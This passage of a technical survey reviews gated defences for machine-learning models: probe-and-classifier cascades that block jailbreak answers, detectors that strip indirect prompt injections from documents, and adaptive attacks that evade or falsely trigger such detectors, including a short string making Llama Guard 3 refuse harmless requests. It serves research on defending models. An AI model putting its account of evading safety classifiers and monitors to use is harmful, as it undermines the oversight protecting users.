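3. The system combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

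The probe has to judge an unfinished answer, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. An exchange labelled harmful may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get z̄_t, and weight the loss at each position t by

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / [sum over all positions of exp(z̄/τ)],

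where τ controls how unequal the weights are. Positions with low scores count for little, so the probe can treat the harmless opening as harmless. A confident mistake on a harmless exchange counts heavily, which is sensible because one false alarm during an answer can cut off the rest.

The table compares four systems. The last column gives the number of attacks per million queries that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The queries came from people hired to break the safeguards.

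| System | Computing cost, relative to last generation | Production traffic refused | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

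In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of what running the larger classifier on everything would require. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the total to about 5.5%. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, in line with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Even the best first-stage threshold could not have reduced the third system's compute much further, because the small classifier itself accounted for 77% of it.

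The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025, but their table lists 0.073% for the previous generation. The newest system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it. All these rates include harmful requests that the system was right to refuse, so the average over-refusal rate must be lower. The rate may be higher for scientists, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did and has more weight in the final decision.

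The lower failure rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's failure rate, the same number of attempts would produce at most one failure nearly half the time. Still, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the newest system, a much harder test than replaying a fixed set of attacks, and no one found a single method that worked on all eight questions.

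Other companies use similar cascades. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI runs a fast classifier that recognises the topic, then a reasoning model that decides whether to show the answer. A topic filter passes on many harmless biology questions, but the second model checks them before any are refused. Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini reportedly sends about 8% of traffic to a larger model, at roughly 2% of the cost of using that model alone. These figures are hard to reconcile, because checking 8% of traffic would normally cost at least 8% as much as checking all of it. The exchanges passed on may have been much shorter than average, or the figures may come from different tests.

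### Removing an injected instruction

Anthropic's classifiers block an exchange, while CAST and AlphaSteer change the model's activations so that it refuses. Both approaches can leave the user without an answer, which is usually right for a harmful request but not for a harmless one flagged by mistake. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make refusals more useful by steering the model first towards refusing and then towards a constructive alternative.

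The difference between blocking and correcting matters more when the attacker is not the user. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document that a language model reads on the user's behalf. Blocking the input stops the attack but leaves the user's legitimate request unanswered, whereas removing the hidden instruction lets the model complete the task.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, built a hard switch of this kind. A detector classifies each document, and a corrector edits only those it flags. They tried two correctors:

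- Segmentation splits the document into sentences, runs a detector on each and deletes the flagged ones.
- Extraction uses a language model to copy out the injected text, then deletes the longest matching passage from the document.

Existing safety classifiers detected few documents with injected instructions, so Chen and colleagues trained their own detectors on encyclopedia passages and trivia documents, some of which contained such instructions. The best detector, a small model called DeBERTa, reached 99.12% accuracy on trivia documents with injected instructions.

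False alarms depended heavily on the source of the clean documents. The DeBERTa detector trained on encyclopedia passages flagged none of the clean passages in its test set but 12.44% of clean trivia documents. When trained on trivia documents, it flagged 0.22% of clean trivia documents and 0.44% of clean encyclopedia passages. The trivia documents are less fluent, which may be why a detector trained only on polished text flagged more of them. Putting fewer injected documents in the training set reduced false alarms but usually reduced detection even more.

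Segmentation limits the harm from a false alarm, because a clean document loses text only if the detector also flags one of its sentences. Chen and colleagues report that removal rarely deletes information needed to answer the user's question. A document-level false alarm rate of 12.44% may therefore have little effect on the answers.

Segmentation with DeBERTa removed the injected instruction in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack and where the instruction appeared. With Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, it did so in 95% to 99% of cases. Extraction was less reliable, and its removal rate with Qwen2-1.5B fell as low as 42%. DeBERTa was better at judging whole documents, while Qwen2-1.5B was more consistent on sentences. Using DeBERTa for detection and Qwen2-1.5B for removal might therefore work better than the tested combination, which used DeBERTa for both.

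The removal rate alone can be misleading, because a corrector that deleted the entire document would score 100%. A fair test must also check whether the model can still answer the user's question from the remaining text.

A detector that looks for commands without considering the user's request could also delete text the user wanted, such as the steps of a recipe. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) compares each sentence with the user's instruction and removes passages that are incompatible with it. "Preheat the oven" in a retrieved document would then be harmless if the user had asked how to bake bread, but suspicious if the user had asked for a summary of a contract.

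## Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the attacks described so far targeted only the plain model. An attacker who knows about the detector can also look for an input that it lets through, or one that the corrector gets wrong. Protection against such an attacker has to hold for every change within the perturbation budget, because the attacker needs only one that works.

A system with a hard switch is robust at an input x with true class y if one of the following holds for every x′ within the budget, including x itself:

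- The detector flags x′ and the corrector's answer is y.
- The detector does not flag x′ and the plain model's answer is y.

If the detector flags x′, the system discards the plain model's answer even when it is right. The full-knowledge attacks on Vacanti and Van Looveren's autoencoder could do harm this way while barely affecting the plain classifier. For a soft gate, the condition is that the final answer is y for every x′.

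High detection and correction rates do not show that a defense can withstand an attacker who knows about the detector. Suppose each image has 100 perturbations that fool the plain model, and the detector flags 99 of them and the corrector repairs 99. Both rates are 99%, but an attacker who finds the one unflagged perturbation for each image succeeds on every image.

An attacker can also use whichever route works on a given image. Suppose an attacker can get a wrong answer past the detector on 30% of images, and on 50% can produce a version that is flagged but that the corrector still gets wrong. The system is then robust on 50% of images if the larger group contains the smaller one, but on only 20% if the groups do not overlap. The earlier formula, with 70% detection and 50% accuracy after correction, gives 35%.

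### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the gap in difficulty between noticing an attack and undoing it is smaller than it seems. The detectors in his theorem reject whatever they flag. Such a detector is robust at x for distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every x′ within ε of x.

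From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always answers and is robust for distance ε/2 on at least the same share of inputs. It handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

If an attacker has changed a picture of a panda by at most ε/2, the search will find a picture that the detector accepts, because the original is within ε/2 of the attacked picture and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different picture first, that picture is also within ε/2 of the attacked one, so it is within ε of the original. The detector labels every picture it accepts within ε of the original "panda".

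The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, one or two flipped bits always produce an invalid message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. Choosing the nearest valid message corrects only one error. It turns 001 back into 000, but it turns 011 into 111 even if the sender sent 000. In Tramèr's construction, clean images are the valid messages, and the search looks for a clean image near the input.

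The theorem has a converse: a classifier that is robust for distance ε/2 can be turned into a system that resists attacks up to distance ε, by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves the panda picture by ε and the system accepts the result, the point halfway between the two pictures must have the same label as the attacked one. The halfway point is also within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is robust, so both it and the attacked picture are labelled "panda".

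This detector loses clean accuracy because it also rejects clean images near a decision boundary. Its clean accuracy equals the original classifier's accuracy under attack. If the accuracy under AutoAttack of the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench were its true worst case, the resulting detector would be robust at 16/255, twice the usual budget. But it would accept and correctly label only 73.71% of clean images, compared with 93.68% for the leader.

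### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published results were plausible. For each of 14 detectors, he estimated the robust accuracy its results implied, counting rejected attacks as successes:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + missed attacks + the classifier's clean error).

He then compared this with the accuracy of the best available robust classifier at half the distance, and the detector's figure was higher for 12 of the 14. The table shows four detectors that appeared earlier in other contexts.

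| Detector | Data and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* | ImageNet, L-infinity of 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

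Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. This is true of most of the 12, but three exceed the comparison figure by 7 points or less.

The main cause is that most of the papers used fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Tramèr treats those results as worst-case estimates, though some may not have been intended that way. The detection rates can be accurate for the attacks tested but still be weak evidence about other attacks within the same budget.

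Some detectors were tested against adaptive attacks, but the attacks were probably weak. A 2021 detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could reliably catch.

Results for certified defences fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

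### Limits of the theorem

Detection can still be useful under the theorem where rejecting inputs is acceptable, because a system that may reject inputs can cover twice the distance of one that must classify every input.

The result also doesn't prove that the 12 detectors fail. The classifiers it implies would have to search every image within ε/2, which is far too slow for a real network, and unlimited searching may make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts this, reasonably, though without proof, because adversarial training can already get 100% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images right. The difficulty is doing the same on new images, which suggests a shortage of data rather than computing power.

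The theorem also does not cover patches if their size is measured as the area of a contiguous region. The proof requires two small changes to add up to a change of limited size. Small patches in opposite corners of a picture don't meet this requirement, because a single patch covering both corners would fill nearly the whole picture.

A detector that passes the comparison can still be evaded. One of the two that passed, a statistical test that adds noise to the input, implied 66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the best classifier's 79%. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes an attack that evades it.

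### A gated system is a classifier

A gated system that assigns a class to every image, rejecting none, is a classifier, however many parts it has. Any limit that holds for all classifiers therefore applies to it at the full distance ε, not ε/2.

In Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem, no classifier beats a coin flip on average across L-infinity and L1 attacks, so a gate that chooses between an L-infinity corrector and an L1 corrector can't either. Tramèr also cites tasks on which every classifier with high accuracy on clean inputs must have low accuracy under attack, and a gate cannot avoid that trade-off. Natural photographs may be different, since human vision seems to be accurate on both clean and attacked images.

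A fair evaluation compares a gated system's accuracy under adaptive attack with that of adversarially trained models at the same perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an accuracy above 73.71% would have led RobustBench in April 2026, so a paper claiming that result for a small detector and a simple filter would need very strong evidence.

The theorem also explains why the perfect gate in Bai and colleagues' existence proof is hard to find. The gate would have to recognise, for every perturbation within the budget, when the accurate model is wrong. If the system rejected the inputs that model gets wrong instead of correcting them, it would be a robust detector. Tramèr's construction would turn that detector into a classifier that matches the accurate model's clean accuracy and loses almost none of it under attacks half the size.

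A good corrector already provides a detector. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) points out that in classification, if the model disagrees with a defence that answers correctly, the model is wrong. This does not work for generative tasks, where two different answers can both be acceptable. For a classifier, a separate detector in front of a reliable corrector mainly saves computation.

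### Testing the whole system

An attack designed against the model alone isn't built to evade the detector, so it often leaves traces that an attacker who knew about the detector would remove. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods by including each detector in the objective of the attack against it. They concluded that the properties people had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. RLT also lost most of its protection when Yun and colleagues included its score in the attack.

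An attack can sometimes evade a detector without being designed to. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tests a detector for unsafe language-model inputs and outputs against an attack optimised only to make the model answer. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests with one model and 94% with another, and the detector flagged none of them. The paper calls the attack adaptive, but the attack does not use the detector's score, so one that did should do at least as well.

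A hard switch can also make a gradient-based test misleading. The switch is either on or off, and a tiny change to the image usually doesn't flip it, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to cross the threshold. If the detector flags an image, a standard attack follows the gradient through the corrector, even when a small change in another direction would get a wrong answer past the detector. The attack then fails for lack of a useful gradient and the system looks robust, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

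Testers can avoid much of the problem by using the detector's continuous score instead of its decision, and by attacking each route through the gate separately. They can substitute a smooth approximation for a step that has no useful gradient, and average over many runs if a step is random. *GateDrain* (2026), which studies gates that pass uncertain inputs from a small device to a cloud server, uses both techniques. An attack that needs no gradients is a useful extra check.

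*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that every attacked image stays within the budget, and reporting how often the attack succeeds. Otherwise, a detector can look strong only because the attack was weak. Robustness should never improve as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If measured robustness does improve, the attack is missing perturbations that work.

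### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) apply adversarial training to the detector and leave the classifier unchanged, a method they call RADAR. They start with a separate detector network that distinguishes clean images from PGD images. They then attack the classifier and detector together, train the detector on an equal mix of clean and newly attacked images, and repeat.

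The table gives averages over six network architectures, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The adaptive attack is Orthogonal-PGD, which was also used in training. An attack succeeds if it fools the classifier and evades a detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate. The ImageNet results use a subset of 50 classes.

| Data set | AUC under PGD, before RADAR | AUC under adaptive attack, before | AUC under adaptive attack, after | Adaptive attacks that succeed, before and after |
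|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84%, 1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98%, 0% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98%, 0% |

The first two columns of results show that a detector with a perfect score against PGD can still fail against an attacker who knows about it. An AUC of 0.00 is much worse than guessing, which would give 0.5. It means the detector rated the attacked images as more normal than nearly all the clean ones.

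The results after retraining are too good to accept without further tests. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which has 93.43% clean accuracy, Tramèr's formula gives at least 88% robust accuracy at 16/255. That implies that a classifier exists with at least 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, over 14 points higher than the RobustBench leader.

The tests also show the warning sign described above. Lapid and colleagues report that detection generally improved as the budget grew, and that up to 17% of adaptive attacks succeeded at smaller budgets. An attacker allowed 16/255 can also use those smaller perturbations, so the true success rate at 16/255 must be at least 17% for at least one detector. One possible reason is the step size of 0.03, which is about half the budget at 16/255 and nearly all of it at 8/255. If every test used this step size, the attack could not make fine adjustments.

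The detector's false alarms affect clean images, although Lapid and colleagues write that there is no trade-off with clean accuracy because the classifier stays the same.

*Are Odds Really Odd?* gives a reason for caution about retraining detectors in general. A detector retrained on attacks that imitated the logits of clean images caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 1.7% when the attacker also targeted the retrained detector.

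Vashagh and Razavi-Far report more modest, more believable results. Their detector, called a verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it to recover the true label of images that fool the classifier and also challenge the verifier. In use, the system flags an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier chose.

The next table shows what share of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector, at a false alarm rate of about 5%. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 and the L2 budget is 3.0. Each of the four older detectors, one of which is a simplified Mahalanobis detector, faced an L-infinity attack aimed at its own score.

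| Data set | Four older detectors, L-infinity | Verifier, L-infinity | Verifier, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% to 100% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 97.0% to 98.6% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 99.7% to 100% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Training on adaptive attacks accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without it, the share of attacks that got through in a CIFAR-10 test rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The other part of the method, which makes training attacks resemble the target class inside the network, improved the verifier's clean accuracy but made it easier to evade.

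The L2 budgets are not comparable across data sets, so the verifier may be no better at handling L2 attacks on STL-10, even though the L2 column seems to show much better protection there. On a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, an L-infinity change of 8/255 has an L2 size of at most about 1.74, so the L2 attack had a much larger budget than the one used in training. STL-10 images are normally 96 pixels wide, which raises the maximum to about 5.2, so an L2 budget of 3.0 is comparatively small.

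More than half of the L-infinity attacks get past the verifier, so it is far from reliable. But the claim is at least plausible, because on CIFAR-10 Tramèr's formula gives only about 30% robust accuracy at 8/255, well below the 79% that his comparison classifier reached at 4/255.

### Provoking false alarms

An attacker who cannot fool the classifier may still set off the detector. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) added words to ordinary texts so that a detector flagged them while the classifier still gave the right label. The attack needs only the labels and confidence scores that the two models return.

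With RoBERTa classifying IMDb reviews, FGWS flagged 7.9% of the original texts and 78.4% of the altered ones. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 95.1% to 98.9% because the attack rejected words that would have made it misclassify the text. Rusert lists false alarm rates of 12% to 80% across three detectors and four data sets, but these figures match the increase in the share of texts flagged after the attack. The detectors' accuracy implies that they flagged 25% to 97% of the altered texts.

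Rusert's main concern is that moderators will stop trusting the detector. Three people judged whether texts were under attack, and they agreed with the detector on 87% of ordinary texts but only 41% of the altered ones. In a gated system, the attack directly makes the corrector run when it should not. The system's accuracy on clean inputs then falls towards that of an always-on defence, and it can fall further if the attacker picks inputs that the corrector gets wrong.

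Rusert's proposed defence ignores the detector when the classifier is confident. On AG News, a set of news articles, this raised the share of altered texts that FGWS correctly passed from 34.9% to 82.6%, but it lowered the detection of ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%. An attacker could exploit the rule by making the classifier confident in a wrong answer. Retraining another detector on the altered texts helped much less, raising its accuracy on new altered texts only from 11.0% to 16.4% with RoBERTa on short film reviews.

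An attacker can also cause false alarms on other people's requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) reports that a string of about 30 characters could make Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier for chatbots, block over 97% of harmless requests. This attack is harder than sending one's own request because the attacker must first get the string into the victim's requests, for example through a tampered prompt template.

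Other attacks try to eliminate the time a gate saves. *A Panda?* (2020) tested networks that stop early on easy images and found that faint perturbations could remove all the savings. Adversarial training did not prevent this. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes similar attacks on language models, some of which slowed the model by a factor of up to five.

Such an attack may not require a perturbation. In *Denial of Deadline* (2026), an ordinary user sends valid inputs that tend to need the slower path, such as complex video scenes. Other users' requests run on the same equipment, so their answers arrive too late to be useful.

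A gated diffusion purifier would be an obvious target. In the earlier DiffPure example, an attacker who triggered the detector on every image would make the system about 20 times slower. *GateDrain* proposes limiting how much work the gate may pass on. For a corrector, the designer would also have to decide what happens to flagged inputs above the limit. If they went to the model uncorrected, an attacker could use up the limit with false alarms and then send a real attack.

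### Attackers with less knowledge

Defenders of grey-box tests can reply that many real attackers do not know about the detector, let alone its weights. A detector can work well against these attackers. In *Shapes are not enough*, attacks fooled a particle-physics classifier about 70% of the time without a defence and 5 to 8% of the time when a detector filtered them.

Limited access can also make adaptive attacks harder. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that looks for suspicious sequences of queries rather than judging each input separately. An adaptive attack produced adversarial images, but only by adding a lot of noise. Some stronger attacks need information that queries alone do not provide. To estimate it, an attacker would have to send many similar inputs, which the detector would probably notice.

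This evidence supports the narrower claim that withholding information and monitoring queries make attacks harder. Both studies assume a level of attacker knowledge instead of observing it, so they do not show what real attackers know. Lapid and colleagues assume the opposite, that sophisticated attackers will have partial knowledge of the defence, but they also offer no field data.

The reply is also weaker when an attacker can build a substitute for the defence, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet. A detector that monitors queries cannot detect that preparation, because the attacker does it without using the defended system.
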